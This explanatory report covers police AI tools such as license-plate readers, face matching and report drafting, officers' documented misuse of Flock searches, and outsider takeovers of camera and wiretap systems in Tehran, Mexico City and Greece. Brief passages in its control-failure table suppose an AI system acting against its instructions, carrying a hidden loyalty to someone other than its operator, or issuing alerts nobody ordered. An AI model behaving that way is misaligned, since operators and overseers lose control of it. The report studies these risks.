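# Whether AI built for law enforcement could be turned against its operators, and how control of state-deployed AI is assured

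## Police AI systems and the ways control of them can fail

Law enforcement agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to examine more images, recordings and records than their staff could by hand. The software reads license plates, matches faces, searches video and drafts reports, and some recent products carry out parts of an investigation. Each system gives the person directing it power over someone else, such as the power to find their car, identify their face or shape the written account of their arrest. The question of control is who holds that power and who can take it away.

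### What police use today

The oldest of these tools recognize things in pictures. License-plate readers date back to the mid-1970s in the United Kingdom, where they were used in terrorism investigations, according to Pew Research Center's *What We Know* (2026). Face-matching software compares a face in a photograph or video with a collection of known faces and returns the most likely matches. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that the FBI's nine "high-impact" uses of AI include face recognition and automatic vehicle identification.

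Newer police AI products search evidence and draft reports. In January 2026, a startup called Longeye was working with 12 agencies to test software that lets detectives search hours of jail calls, interviews and police footage, according to Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026). San Francisco police were then piloting Draft One, from the police-equipment company Axon, for citations and lesser cases. Draft One turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a first draft of the report. Such products leave the officer to review the draft, as Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* explains. Drones add more footage to search. Biometric Update's *Police drone programs raise questions about use of AI, facial recognition* describes how a department may buy drones for missing-person cases and end up sending them to 911 calls before any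 officer arrives.

AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions and not only by answering questions, are at an early stage in policing. In July 2026 eSleuth AI (2026) announced a five-year deal with the 32-officer police department of Eloy, Arizona. The company promises "thousands" of agents that search case records, dispatch data and digital evidence for leads. Its release describes software that analyzes and ranks while officers make every decision, so the software only loosely fits this definition of an agent. Axon's Assistant (Axon, 2026) comes a little closer to taking action by helping officers create "be on the lookout" alerts, which tell other officers whom or what to watch for. In The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*, Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, says he expects future systems to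 take in all of a department's data and name the most likely suspect, and that police would then have to work backwards to check the answer.

Nobody has a good national count of how many departments use these tools. In a 2025 University of Michigan survey of that state's sheriffs and police chiefs, 26 percent said their agency used plate readers, 10 percent face recognition and 3 percent AI or other predictive tools, the public radio station WCMU (2025) reported. The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) reports that 83 percent of the agencies at an April 2026 meeting had formally deployed at least one AI tool. But the meeting was invitation-only, Microsoft hosted and funded it, and the 13 agencies there, mostly from the West Coast, are hardly typical. About three quarters of US departments have fewer than 25 officers and so very few technical staff,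 the Federation of American Scientists notes. These departments have to rely on their suppliers. AI features often reach a department through a routine software update or contract renewal, according to Police1's *AI*, an article written for commanders, so a department may be using AI that its chief never decided to adopt.

### One plate through a reader network

A license-plate reader network uses roadside cameras to record passing plates in a database that police can search. Flock Safety owns the largest in the United States. In August 2026 the Washington Post published an investigation of the network, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*. Flock told the Post that it had more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, that they made 20 billion plate scans a month, and that the network had 140,000 active users.

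In late November, the Arizona Daily Star's *Arizona police access Flock's national database for free, and with no contract* still put Flock's total at more than 120,000 cameras. Earlier that month, Pew Research Center compared Flock's figure with the roughly 110,000 cameras found by volunteer mappers and a private researcher's list of as many as 175,000. The pages on which police agencies disclose their own use of Flock accounted for only 39,465. Flock does not publish its camera locations, so outsiders cannot confirm the total.

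When a car passes one of these cameras, the camera photographs it. Software then reads the plate and notes the make, color, body type and any distinguishing marks, and the system adds the time and place. *How an Automatic License Plate Recognition System Works* (Lieberman, 2026) describes this sequence for Flock. The record doesn't include the driver's name, but police can look up the plate's registered owner elsewhere.

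The encrypted record then goes to Amazon's cloud. Flock deletes it after 30 days unless the customer has chosen another period (Flock Safety, *License Plate Reader Policy*, 2025). The company plans to cut the standard period to seven days from January 1, 2027 (SlashGear, *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?*), but existing customers can keep their current period (The Spokesman-Review, *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network*).

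Meanwhile the software compares the sedan's plate with alert lists, which Flock calls hot lists. Some entries come from national databases, such as the FBI's National Crime Information Center, and local police can add others. If the plate matches an entry, the software alerts authorized users. In Los Altos, California, the alert appears on the patrol car's computer, according to a city police guide.

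Flock tells officers to confirm the license plate by eye before they act on an alert. The company says its software reads characters with over 96 percent accuracy. At 20 billion scans a month, that could still mean several hundred million wrong readings, though the software withholds low-confidence readings. Flock also cites fewer than nine errors per million alerts, but that figure covers only errors that people noticed and reported.

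An officer can also search for the sedan when it is not on any list. Anyone with a login can type in the plate and see where cameras have recorded it, without a warrant. An officer who lacks the plate number can search by description, and Flock's FreeForm feature accepts ordinary phrases such as "red pickup truck with a dog in the bed". Since December 2025 every search has required an offense type from a menu. A typed reason is optional unless the officer's agency requires one or the officer picks "Other", according to Flock's *Offense Type Dropdown* (Thomas, 2025). Los Altos requires a reason and a case or event number. Flock has said it will require a case code from all its police customers by the end of 2026, with a bypass for emergencies.

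The search can reach far beyond the officer's own town, because camera owners may share their data with other agencies, and many share it widely. De Boer's *Only a Third of Flock's Surveillance Cameras Appear in Public Agency Records* cites Pew figures showing that, among agencies that disclose their sharing, the median agency shares with 217 other organizations. KCUR's *Flock data from Kansas City, Kansas, got searched 1 million times* (2026) reports that police searched that city's police plate data almost 1.1 million times in part of 2026, though it gives inconsistent periods for the count, ranging from 30 days to six months. The most frequent searchers were the Houston police, the Dallas police and the California Highway Patrol.

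An agency can search Flock data without having its own cameras. Arizona agencies with no Flock cameras or paid contract ran more than 110,000 searches over roughly four years, the Arizona Daily Star reported. By contrast, Boulder, Colorado, switched off "national lookup", the setting that let out-of-state police search its data for a given plate, in June 2025, according to the city's *Flock Safety*.

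Each search leaves an entry in an audit log, which under Flock's policy lists the username, date, time, purpose and plate. The agency that owns the cameras sees less of this entry than the agency whose officer ran the search. In a December 2025 email to customers, Flock Safety (2025) announced that camera owners' logs would no longer show the officer's name, the plate or the typed reason, in order to protect investigations and officers' safety. Thomas, writing for the company that same week, still listed typed reasons among the contents of those logs, so Flock's two accounts conflict. If the email is accurate about names, a town that notices a strange search of its cameras can tell from its log which agency ran the search, but not which officer.

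### Operators and legitimate control

The operator of an AI system is the agency, and the people in it, authorized to run it. Control is legitimate only when authorized people use the system for lawful purposes and answer to someone outside the chain of command. An authorized operator can still use the system unlawfully and without outside accountability.

Michael Steffman, the police chief of Braselton, a small town in Georgia, had valid access to Flock, a license-plate reader system. He looked up the plates of a former girlfriend and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times, according to search logs cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The searches of the woman's car went on for about 13 months, many of them between midnight and 4 a.m. The cameras, database and search log all worked properly. State agents arrested Steffman in November 2025 on charges of stalking, harassment and misuse of a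 license-plate reader, which is a crime in Georgia. He died the following April, before a trial, so no court ruled on the charges.

A log restrains a police chief only if someone he does not command reads it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026) notes that in some towns the chief also administers the Flock account. "Who do you turn the chief of police in to?" Steffman's former girlfriend asked the Post. The Georgia Bureau of Investigation, a state agency, took up her case only after a judge had refused her a restraining order for lack of evidence and suggested that she complain to the county sheriff, whose office passed the case on.

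### Five ways control can fail

Steffman's searches illustrate one of five ways legitimate control can fail. The phrase "turned against its operators" means something different in each.

| How control fails | What "turned against its operators" means | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Insider misuse: an officer with valid access uses the system for a purpose that is not allowed. | One member of the agency abuses the agency's own tool, and the victim is often a member of the public. | Court files, internal investigations, search logs |
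| Takeover by outsiders: people with no right of access, such as criminals or a foreign state, use the system. | The agency's tool serves an adversary, who could track police officers with it. | Known break-ins, security tests |
| The supplier builds in a behavior that the agency does not want, or withholds one that it needs. | The system follows the company's wishes ahead of the agency's. | Contracts, court rulings, technical inspections |
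| The system itself acts against its instructions. | The phrase is literally true: software works against the people directing it. | Experiments on AI models |
| Commanders use an obedient system unlawfully. | The operators keep full control, and the harm falls on the public. | Legal and political theory, experiments on whether models obey unlawful orders |

Steffman held a commander's rank, but his searches count as insider misuse because he ran them for himself. In unlawful command, an agency's leaders direct its systems to an official task that the law forbids, and officers and software carry it out. This failure is hard to find in the records that reveal stalking by an insider, because no one steals a login and no one has to break an agency rule.

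The kinds of evidence also differ in what they can prove. Court files show that insider misuse happens, but they cover only the officers who were caught. A security test can show that someone could break into a system, but not that anyone has. Contracts show what a supplier is allowed to do. Experiments can show how an AI model behaves in a staged situation, but researchers then have to argue that a police deployment would resemble it.

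Not every kind of police AI is open to all five failures. When a plate reader misreads a plate, it would be a stretch to call the error disobedience. A system can act against its instructions once it chooses its own steps. For example, an agent asked to research a case might issue a lookout alert that nobody ordered. Suppliers, by contrast, can already affect many agencies at once. When Flock made the offense-type menu compulsory, it changed how officers search at thousands of agencies. That change was meant to improve oversight, but a supplier could make an unwelcome change in the same way.

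A safeguard against one failure can be useless against another, or make it worse. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, can keep out a thief who has bought an officer's password, but it doesn't stop a police chief from misusing the system through his own account. A supplier could limit what commanders can do by building a system that refuses unlawful orders, but the supplier would then be deciding which orders count as unlawful.

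## Records of officers misusing license-plate readers

The fullest public record of insiders misusing police AI concerns license-plate readers, whose logs tie each search to a username. A newspaper and a law firm have each collected cases from across the United States, but their totals differ because they counted different things.

### Two collections of cases

An August 2026 Washington Post investigation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran, found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with, or accused of, using plate readers for unauthorized purposes. The reporters read thousands of pages of court documents and internal police reports and interviewed seven alleged victims. In 26 of the cases, police or prosecutors said the officer had spied on a wife, a girlfriend, an ex, an ex's new partner or a woman the officer wanted to meet. The actual number could be higher, because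 authorities did not say who the target was in some of the other cases. Forty-six cases involved Flock's system, and the rest involved competing products.

The larger collection is the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), where ALPR stands for automatic license-plate reader. The Institute is a civil liberties law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers, so it has a stake in the argument. The database takes cases from news reports and public records, and leaves out toll cameras, speed cameras and readers mounted on vehicles. Some of the Post's cases first appeared in the Institute's list, so the two counts overlap and neither confirms the other.

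The list has grown very fast. In April 2026 the Institute knew of 14 cases in which officers had allegedly tracked romantic interests, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*. By late August the database held 170 incidents of all kinds, as Jarrett (2026), in *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use*, reported. A copy from mid-October holds 279. A recount of that copy by type gives these totals:

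| Type | What the Institute counts under it | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Non-law-enforcement use | Personal misuse by an officer, or misuse of an unspecified kind | 131 |
| Stalking | Tracking a current, former or hoped-for partner, a romantic rival or a relative | 82 |
| Error | A camera misread a plate, or an officer misread the data | 36 |
| Other misuse | Policy breaches, unauthorized data sharing and miscellaneous abuse | 28 |
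| No type given | Both entries concern an individual officer | 2 |

The headline figure overstates the number of rogue officers. Excluding the errors and the "other misuse" entries leaves 215, and these vary widely in seriousness. "Non-law-enforcement use" includes both a Georgia deputy who ran searches on himself and a Charlotte officer accused of looking up an undercover investigator's car at a drug suspect's request.

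The entries also differ in what they count. Eight come from one round of suspensions in DeKalb County, Georgia, with one entry for each employee, while a single entry for San Francisco covers more than 1.6 million searches by out-of-state authorities.

Each entry's date is supposed to show when the misuse began or, if the Institute doesn't know that, when the case became public. Just over half the entries, 142, are dated July to October 2026, but this doesn't show that misuse surged last summer, because many of those dates are when the case became public. At least two dates are wrong. The October copy dates a case from Sharonville, Ohio, to December 2026, which was still in the future, and dates an Indiana deputy's searches to December 2025 but describes them as running from January to August 2026.

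One of the best-known entries is disputed. The Institute describes a Texas deputy's nationwide search in May 2025 as a hunt for a woman suspected of having an abortion. Flock replied that the sheriff's office was looking for her as a missing person and never investigated her for a crime. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had publicized the case, quoted Flock's statement.

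### Braselton, Lufkin and Indianapolis

Michael Steffman, the Braselton police chief, looked up the plates of his former girlfriend and her daughter about 600 times. The couple had met on a dating app in 2022 and split up in late 2023. Afterwards he let her know that he was watching by texting her about her trips to the doctor or the grocery store, sometimes within minutes, though he worked 15 miles from her home. She installed cameras around the house. She told the Post that she asked a mechanic three times to check her car for trackers.

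In July 2024 she pressed Steffman for an explanation. He told her he had used a "Flock camera" and promised never to look again. She believed him until she heard on the local news about Have I Been Flocked, a website that compiles police search logs from public-records requests, and looked up her own plate. The searches stopped in August 2025, the month she asked a court for a restraining order. After arresting Steffman that November, state investigators said he had used the system to harass and stalk "multiple individuals". He died before trial, so this remains an allegation. The Institute for Justice also lists a second, unnamed Braselton officer, whom the town fired and referred for prosecution over alleged misuse in 2024 and 2025.

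A records request from USA TODAY alerted police in Lufkin, Texas, to possible misuse of their Flock system, according to Police1's *Ex-Texas officer sentenced to 5 years after pleading guilty to 100 counts*. The department reviewed searches by two officers and quickly cleared one of them. The Texas Rangers, who investigate crimes for the state, found that the other, Zachary Klein, an officer for 11 years, had spent two years tracking his ex-girlfriend, her relatives and men she had dated. On September 30, 2026, he pleaded guilty to 100 felony counts of misuse of official information and received five years in prison.

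The number of searches Klein ran is less clear. The Institute's entry, which still covers the case only up to his indictment, gives an alleged total of more than 10,000. The district attorney later gave a figure of 25,000, which over two years would be more than 30 a day. USA TODAY's *Prolific Flock misuser sent to prison* describes these as improper Flock searches, whereas Police1 describes them as misuses of information across several police databases. His plea covers 100 counts and does not establish the total. He did not admit to stalking. The state agreed not to pursue stalking charges, and his lawyer stresses that none of the counts concerned stalking, threats or domestic violence.

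Klein's misuse also hurt the agency that gave him the login. He was the lead investigator in an intoxicated-manslaughter case, and the district attorney told USA TODAY that the prosecution may collapse because Klein is no longer a credible witness. Lufkin has suspended its Flock system. Texas governor Greg Abbott cited Klein's case when he barred local agencies from spending state money on Flock cameras.

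An Indianapolis officer faces multiple criminal charges for allegedly tracking the license plates of fellow officers, including one she had dated, according to the Institute for Justice's database, which records no conviction in the case. This is the most literal way an officer can turn such a tool against its operators, since police drive past the same cameras as everyone else. The database lists four other Indianapolis officers, all accused of tracking partners, exes or other people in their private lives. One of them allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, so the searches would have been logged under the colleague's name.

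At least a dozen entries describe someone using a plate reader to follow a co-worker. In Joliet, Illinois, prosecutors charged a lieutenant who had allegedly tracked a female officer 153 times. Three employees of the police department in Cheektowaga, New York, were suspended over claims that they had tracked a co-worker. A Wisconsin sheriff's deputy told the Post that a fellow deputy she had been involved with searched her plate 16 times in one day, and that she didn't leave her house for a week.

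### Allegations and convictions

Only six of the 279 entries record a plea, a conviction or a sentence. Klein's case brings the total to seven, and that of Jarmarus Brown, an officer in Orange City, Florida, brings it to eight. Brown's entry mentions only charges, but he has since pleaded no contest to unauthorized use of computers and received five years of probation and a $618 fine.

Sentences have varied widely. A Kansas lieutenant, Victor Heiar, got 18 months of probation for computer crime and stalking. A Pennsylvania officer who had used a plate reader from a competitor of Flock served about 11 months in jail. The longest term the Post reported was six years, for Alexander Vanny, a former California deputy. His sentence doesn't show how courts punish misuse of Flock alone, because the jury convicted him on 10 charges and prosecutors described a campaign that also included a hidden camera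 in a bathroom.

The small number of convictions has several possible causes. Many of the cases are only months old. Some agencies let an officer resign or imposed their own discipline, and prosecutors do not always have a law that covers the misuse. In Idaho, where misusing a plate reader is not in itself a crime, the attorney general's office said it could not prove a crime by a sheriff who had searched repeatedly for his wife's car. The sheriff said he was testing the system's reliability. Officers may have misused the system without being charged, and pending charges may end in acquittal.

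### How common is misuse?

Flock calls abuse "rare" and cites its 140,000 monthly active users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Several police officers arrested for using controversial Flock AI license plate reader*. David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in Flock, told the Post that the known cases were "an infinitesimally small number". Dividing the Post's 46 Flock cases by 140,000 users gives 0.033 percent, or about one user in 3,000.

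That fraction is not the rate of misuse, because the 46 are only the officers who were caught and whose cases reporters could find. Their cases also span several years, while the 140,000 are the people who used Flock in a single month. Counting everyone who has held a login over those years would lower the share, and counting undetected misuse would raise it, but nobody knows by how much in either case.

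The fraction is also unstable. The Institute's October list has 206 entries on personal or unspecified misuse of Flock, or about one for every 680 of the same 140,000 users. The apparent rate more than quadrupled in two months. Officers' behavior seems unlikely to have changed that much, but more people were looking for misuse. USA TODAY alone counts at least 27 police and sheriff's office employees who were arrested, fired, put on leave or placed under investigation as a result of its reporting.

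Georgia accounts for 85 of the Institute's 279 entries, about 30 percent, but has only 8,944 of the roughly 110,000 Flock cameras that volunteers have mapped, or 8 percent, according to Pew Research Center. California has 15,450 cameras and ten entries, so Georgia has about 15 times as many entries per camera. Georgia's officers may misuse the readers somewhat more often, but a gap that wide more likely reflects how hard each state looks for misuse and what it does about the cases it finds. Georgia has made misuse a crime, and its Bureau of Investigation takes up cases that local agencies refer to it.

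At least 20 officials had been arrested in Georgia by the end of July, according to Reason's *Georgia Has Arrested At Least 20 Officials* (2026). AJC's *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (2026) links the cases to software Flock introduced in April that flags unusual searches for supervisors. Only about a quarter of agencies had switched it on by August. In November, CBS News Atlanta's *Former Georgia police officer charged with misuse of license plate reader system* (2026) counted more than three dozen officials arrested or charged since August.

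A count of officers who misused the readers also doesn't show how many searches each one ran. In Macon County, North Carolina, one deputy ran 28 percent of the sheriff's office's Flock searches over two years, more than 3,500 in total, according to Carolina Public Press' *Tracking Flock use in a small county* (2026). The sheriff's office fired him in October for misuse. The published log doesn't show how many of those searches were improper, and a state investigation continues.

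Measuring the rate of misuse would require checking every user's searches over a fixed period at randomly chosen agencies, which neither collection did. Without such a check, people in the same department can disagree about how common misuse is. Coty Hall, a former officer in Niceville, Florida, who pleaded no contest to misuse, stalking and battery, told the Post that "pretty much everybody" there used the system improperly. His former chief replied that an audit had found only one person breaking the rules. Hall had an obvious motive to overstate how many others misused the system, as the chief did to understate it.

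### Two readings of the same cases

Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, told the Post that misuse of its systems is inevitable and that the company focuses on helping agencies catch offenders afterwards. "We're not going to change humans," he said. In a talk in April, he cited a case like Steffman's in which investigators had used Flock's own logs. He took this as evidence that the safeguards were working. Savannah's mayor, Van Johnson, reached the same conclusion when his city fired six police employees after the audit software flagged their searches.

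Eva Galperin, EFF's director of cybersecurity, also calls abuse inevitable, but she says Flock's approach and poor supervision by police leaders have done little to protect women from abusive officers. She told the Post that Flock had already claimed to have oversight and guardrails, "and we still see these kinds of abuses". Langley sees a prosecution as the safeguard working, while Galperin focuses on what the victim went through before anyone intervened.

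Savannah is good evidence for Langley's view, because the software flagged the misuse and the city acted. Braselton and Lufkin fit Galperin's view better. Steffman searched for 13 months and Klein for two years, and investigations began only after a victim's complaint in one case and a newspaper's request in the other. The logs helped establish what both men had done but did not deter them.

Langley also argued that the chief in his example would have tracked his ex "one way or another". Some cases support this. A Milwaukee detective charged with misusing Flock admitted to putting a GPS tracker on the victim's car, according to a criminal complaint. But someone has to attach a tracker by hand, and the victim may find it, whereas a plate search leaves nothing on the car.

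Michael Soyfer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, told Reason that the known cases are "just the tip of the iceberg". The rapid growth of his firm's list makes that plausible but doesn't show how many cases remain unknown. The Manhattan Institute's *Automatic License Plate Readers* treats abuse as a risk inherent in any policing technology and recommends rules such as supervisory approval and criminal penalties instead of bans. Officers misuse other police databases too, as Klein did. But both collections cover only plate readers in the United States, so they can't show whether the cameras led to new misuse or gave officers a more powerful tool for misuse that already occurred.

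Audits also catch few of the questionable searches that agencies approve. EFF's *More license plate reader mission creep* (2026) analyzed millions of Flock searches and found that police used the network for purposes well beyond specific criminal investigations, including checking where schoolchildren live. An officer who runs such a search on the agency's behalf is following instructions, so auditors looking for rogue officers would have no reason to flag it.

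## Police systems taken over by outsiders: known cases and security tests

Most of the officers who misused license-plate readers had their own logins, but an outsider has to break in, steal a password or find unprotected equipment. An intelligence service and a drug cartel have reportedly gained access to city camera networks, and people died as a result. Most of the public evidence about outsiders gaining access to American police systems comes from security tests.

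### The cameras of Tehran

Iran installed tens of thousands of cameras in its capital, Tehran, in response to waves of protest. In the subway, authorities use face recognition cameras to identify women not wearing the mandatory headscarf. On February 28, 2026, an Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, at his compound in Tehran. Kang and Mednick (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*, that Israel had tracked him down with the help of the city's street cameras.

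The AP's account of the operation rests on two anonymous sources, an intelligence official who knew about the operation and a person who was briefed on it. Both said that Israel had used hacked cameras along with other intelligence, and that at least one camera showed people's daily movements near the leadership compound, such as where they parked. Only the person who was briefed said that Israel had hacked almost all of Tehran's traffic cameras, had done so for years and had sent the data to servers in Israel. The Israeli prime minister's office did not respond to the AP.

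The Financial Times had published a similar account three weeks earlier, which The Irish Times also ran as *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026). This account attributes the claim about nearly all the cameras to two people familiar with the matter. Neither this account nor the later one names its sources, who could be the same people, so the two support each other less than they seem to. Intelligence officials also have reasons to publicize some of their methods and hide others.

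The earlier break-ins are better documented. In 2021 an Iranian exile group leaked footage of abuses at Tehran's Evin prison. The next year another group claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around the city, and posted gigabytes of footage and internal data. During the 12-day war of June 2025, Israel used Tehran's cameras to find and bomb a meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, according to Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary. The strike injured President Masoud Pezeshkian. That September a senior member of parliament, Mahmoud Nabavian, told Iranian media that "all the cameras at our intersections are in the hands of Israel." If the AP's sources are right, Israel was still using the cameras five months later.

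Iran may have been unable to secure the cameras. Kang and Mednick note that sanctions make it hard for the country to buy current equipment, so it often relies on older systems and pirated software. Nobody has published how Israel got in. Matt Brown, a security researcher who takes connected devices apart to find their flaws, suspects that the cameras were on a private network closed to the internet. He explained in Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* that the designers of such networks tend to assume no intruder will get inside, so they may leave the cameras without passwords.

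Brown also pointed out that intelligence services sometimes tamper with equipment before it reaches the buyer. The AI equivalent would be a model with a hidden loyalty, meaning a disposition, unknown to its operator, to serve someone else.

### What AI added

A network of thousands of cameras produces far more footage than people can watch. Security expert Bruce Schneier told the AP that hackers used to need people to work out where someone was in the footage, but that AI can now do much of this automatically. Experts told the AP that software can search video in real time for a person or vehicle, which once took teams of analysts weeks or months.

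The Financial Times reported that algorithms added details to files on the bodyguards and drivers of senior Iranian officials, including the guards' addresses, hours of duty, routes to work and, above all, whom they usually protected. Intelligence officers call such a record a "pattern of life". Once analysts know which official a guard protects, the guard's arrival at work is a clue to where that official will be, which would explain why a view of parked cars was so useful.

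It is less clear how much of this was AI in today's sense. *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026, The Times of Israel) reports that an official told the Financial Times about "AI tools". But the Financial Times story, as The Irish Times reprinted it, mentions only algorithms and social network analysis, a mathematical method for finding the important people in a web of contacts.

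In both accounts, the software belonged to Israel, and nobody has reported that Israel took over Iran's own face-recognition system. The Tehran case is therefore evidence that an adversary can take over a state's cameras and use its own AI with them, which is a little different from turning police AI against the police.

That difference may shrink as more cameras analyze images themselves. Scientific American reports that some now transmit digital representations of faces along with the video, so that a computer can identify people even in grainy pictures. An intruder in such a system would receive the results of the state's analysis, including any analysis the state had set up to find dissidents.

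The cameras were only one of hundreds of intelligence streams. On the day of the strike, hacked cameras and phone networks indicated that Khamenei's meeting was going ahead, and the CIA also had a human source, which the Financial Times called "even more concrete". Israel also disrupted about a dozen nearby phone towers to keep his guards from receiving a warning. Amit Assa, a former official of Israel's domestic security service, told the AP that cameras matter because they let officers confirm a person's identity before deciding to strike. The public evidence does not show whether the attack would have failed without the cameras.

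Conor Healy, research director of the surveillance publication IPVM, told the AP that the systems authoritarian states build to secure their rule may make their leaders most visible to would-be assassins. Democracies have the same problem. According to Israeli media, Hamas hacked cameras in southern Israel before its attack of October 7, 2023, and used them to watch army patrols. ASIS International (2026) reports that, according to Israel's cyber chief, Iran took over a street camera outside the Weizmann Institute of Science in June 2025, just before it struck the institute.

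### A cartel in Mexico City

A criminal group reportedly used a city's cameras against an FBI official in 2018. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General describes the case in its *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025), which examined how well the FBI protects its work from "ubiquitous technical surveillance", the widespread collection and analysis of data to connect people to things, events or places. The data can come from cameras, phones, bank cards, travel records or online activity.

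While the FBI was working on the "El Chapo" drug cartel case, someone connected to the cartel contacted an FBI agent and said that the cartel had hired a hacker, who watched people going in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out "people of interest". One of them was the FBI's assistant legal attaché. The hacker used this official's phone number to obtain call records and location data, then used the city's cameras to follow the official and identify the people they met with. The cartel used this information to intimidate and, in some instances, kill potential sources and cooperating witnesses.

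The cartel-linked informant described the hacker's hiring, the watch on the embassy and the phone data. The FBI reported the use of the cameras, and the case agent reported the intimidation and killings. The inspector general's staff took the example from the FBI. The public version of their report, which is partly redacted, doesn't give the number of deaths or explain how the hacker reached the cameras, so it could have been through a technical break-in or with help from someone inside.

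The phone's location data might have led the cartel to some of the same meetings, but cameras could show who else was there. The audit doesn't mention AI, and one person watching the camera feeds could have followed a single official. The inspector general had warned in a December 2022 memorandum that advances in data analysis and face recognition had made it easier for hostile states, terrorists and criminal networks to identify FBI personnel and operations.

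In *Surveillance Used by a Drug Cartel*, Schneier concluded that "once you build a surveillance system, you can't control who will use it." One case can't prove this general claim, since a better-defended system might have kept the hacker out. But the FBI did not run Mexico City's cameras, so it could not secure them and could only teach its staff to assume that someone might be watching through them.

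### How the FBI responded

The December 2022 memorandum called the FBI's response to such surveillance "disjointed and inconsistent". Christopher Wray, then the bureau's director, classified the threat as a top-level risk, and senior executives from across the FBI formed a "red team" to find the weak points and plan how to deal with them.

When DOJ OIG asked for the red team's analysis, the FBI gave it one page. The public part consists of three questions, including whether the bureau's existing policies and training were sufficient. The FBI's counterintelligence division had already produced a much more detailed study, *Anatomy of a Case*, of how such surveillance could affect a typical investigation. The office running the red team told the auditors in February 2023 that it had not known of this study. The team saw it the following month but still addressed only general gaps in policy and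 training.

The FBI later said the page was only an outline. In February 2025 it showed the auditors a spreadsheet that matched every weakness in the earlier study to a planned measure or to a risk it had decided to accept. The auditors were satisfied with the spreadsheet, but the plan was still a draft more than two years after their first warning.

After the auditors finished their fieldwork, a data breach exposed gaps in the FBI's procedures for responding to one. Most of the details remain classified. The inspector general recommended that the FBI put one clear chain of authority in charge of such incidents, include every known weakness in its plan, finish a wider strategy and look for ways to offer more advanced training.

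DOJ OIG (2025) announced in its press release that the FBI had agreed with all four recommendations, but the audit records that the FBI neither agreed nor disagreed and promised corrective action. Every FBI employee must now take a 45-minute awareness course, while the advanced courses remain optional and have few places. The FBI's intelligence directorate asked the Justice Department for money to expand the advanced courses in both the 2025 and 2026 budgets, but did not get it.

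DOJ OIG (2026) audited the FBI's own information security and found weaknesses in four of the ten areas it examined. It made 12 recommendations and found that the vulnerabilities behind three earlier recommendations remained. The findings do not show that anyone had broken in.

### Police wiretaps turned on the Greek government

Outsiders took over a police surveillance tool long before AI could search video. Phone companies build wiretapping functions into their networks so that police with a warrant can listen to a suspect's calls. From August 2004 to March 2005, intruders used those functions in Vodafone Greece's network to tap about 100 phones. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the case from parliamentary testimony and technical records.

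The targets included Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis and his wife, the ministers of defense, foreign affairs and justice, and the mayor of Athens. The intruders also tapped top law enforcement officials and senior staff at the Ministry of Public Order, which was responsible for the police. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a tool built for police work being used against the state that relied on it.

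In a lawful wiretap, the phone company enters the request in a management program. The switch, a computer that connects calls, then sends a copy of the conversation to a line the police use. An auditor can compare the lists of requests and active taps, and a tap without a request is a sign of abuse.

Vodafone had received the tapping function in a 2003 software upgrade but had not bought the management program, the usual means of overseeing taps. The intruders secretly installed software on four switches. This software started taps directly and kept its own hidden list of numbers, so the taps left no entry in the records that an auditor would normally check.

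In January 2005 a malfunction stopped some text messages from arriving, and Vodafone asked Ericsson, the Swedish maker of the switches, to find the cause. Ericsson found the unauthorized software and reported it on March 4. Four days later Vodafone's chief executive in Greece ordered technicians to remove it, which probably warned the intruders. That July the company wiped access logs during an upgrade and destroyed visitor records from one of its sites under its normal retention policy. A Greek regulator later fined Vodafone €76 million.

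Investigators never found any recordings, so it is unclear how many calls the intruders listened to. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not establish who the intruders were, or whether they had broken in from outside or had help from an insider. Later press headlines, several of them listed as sources by the podcast Darknet Diaries, pointed toward American intelligence.

### Security tests of Flock's cameras

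Flock Safety has said that nobody has ever compromised its cloud platform. *Has Flock Been Hacked?* (van Pelt, 2026), an article on the campaign website Have I Been Flocked, objects that this claim leaves out flaws in the cameras, exposed networks and misused accounts. Researchers and reporters have found problems of all three kinds.

The security researcher Jon Gaines examined Flock's plate readers and audio sensors, the computers that work with them, and several apps. He reported flaws to the company during 2025 and compiled his findings in a white paper that November. The security blog SimeonOnSecurity (2026) reports 51 findings, though it misdates some of the surrounding events.

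That number doesn't show how dangerous the flaws were. One flaw was that the plate readers stored code without encryption. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47824* (2025), an entry in a public catalog of software flaws, rates it 2 out of 10, or "low". On The Security Ledger's podcast *AI Surveillance* (2025), Gaines and the YouTuber and technologist Benn Jordan discussed how cost-driven design, outdated software and weak security controls left the devices open to abuse.

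Flock Safety (2025) replied that an attacker would need physical access to a device and close knowledge of its internal hardware. These requirements would make a remote attack on thousands of cameras at once much harder. But Flock's cameras stand beside public roads, so physical access is easier to get than in a locked server room. The company added that none of the flaws affected its customers' ability to do their public safety work, but this does not rule out an outsider using the cameras too. In Tehran, if the press accounts are right, the cameras kept working for Iran while Israel watched through them.

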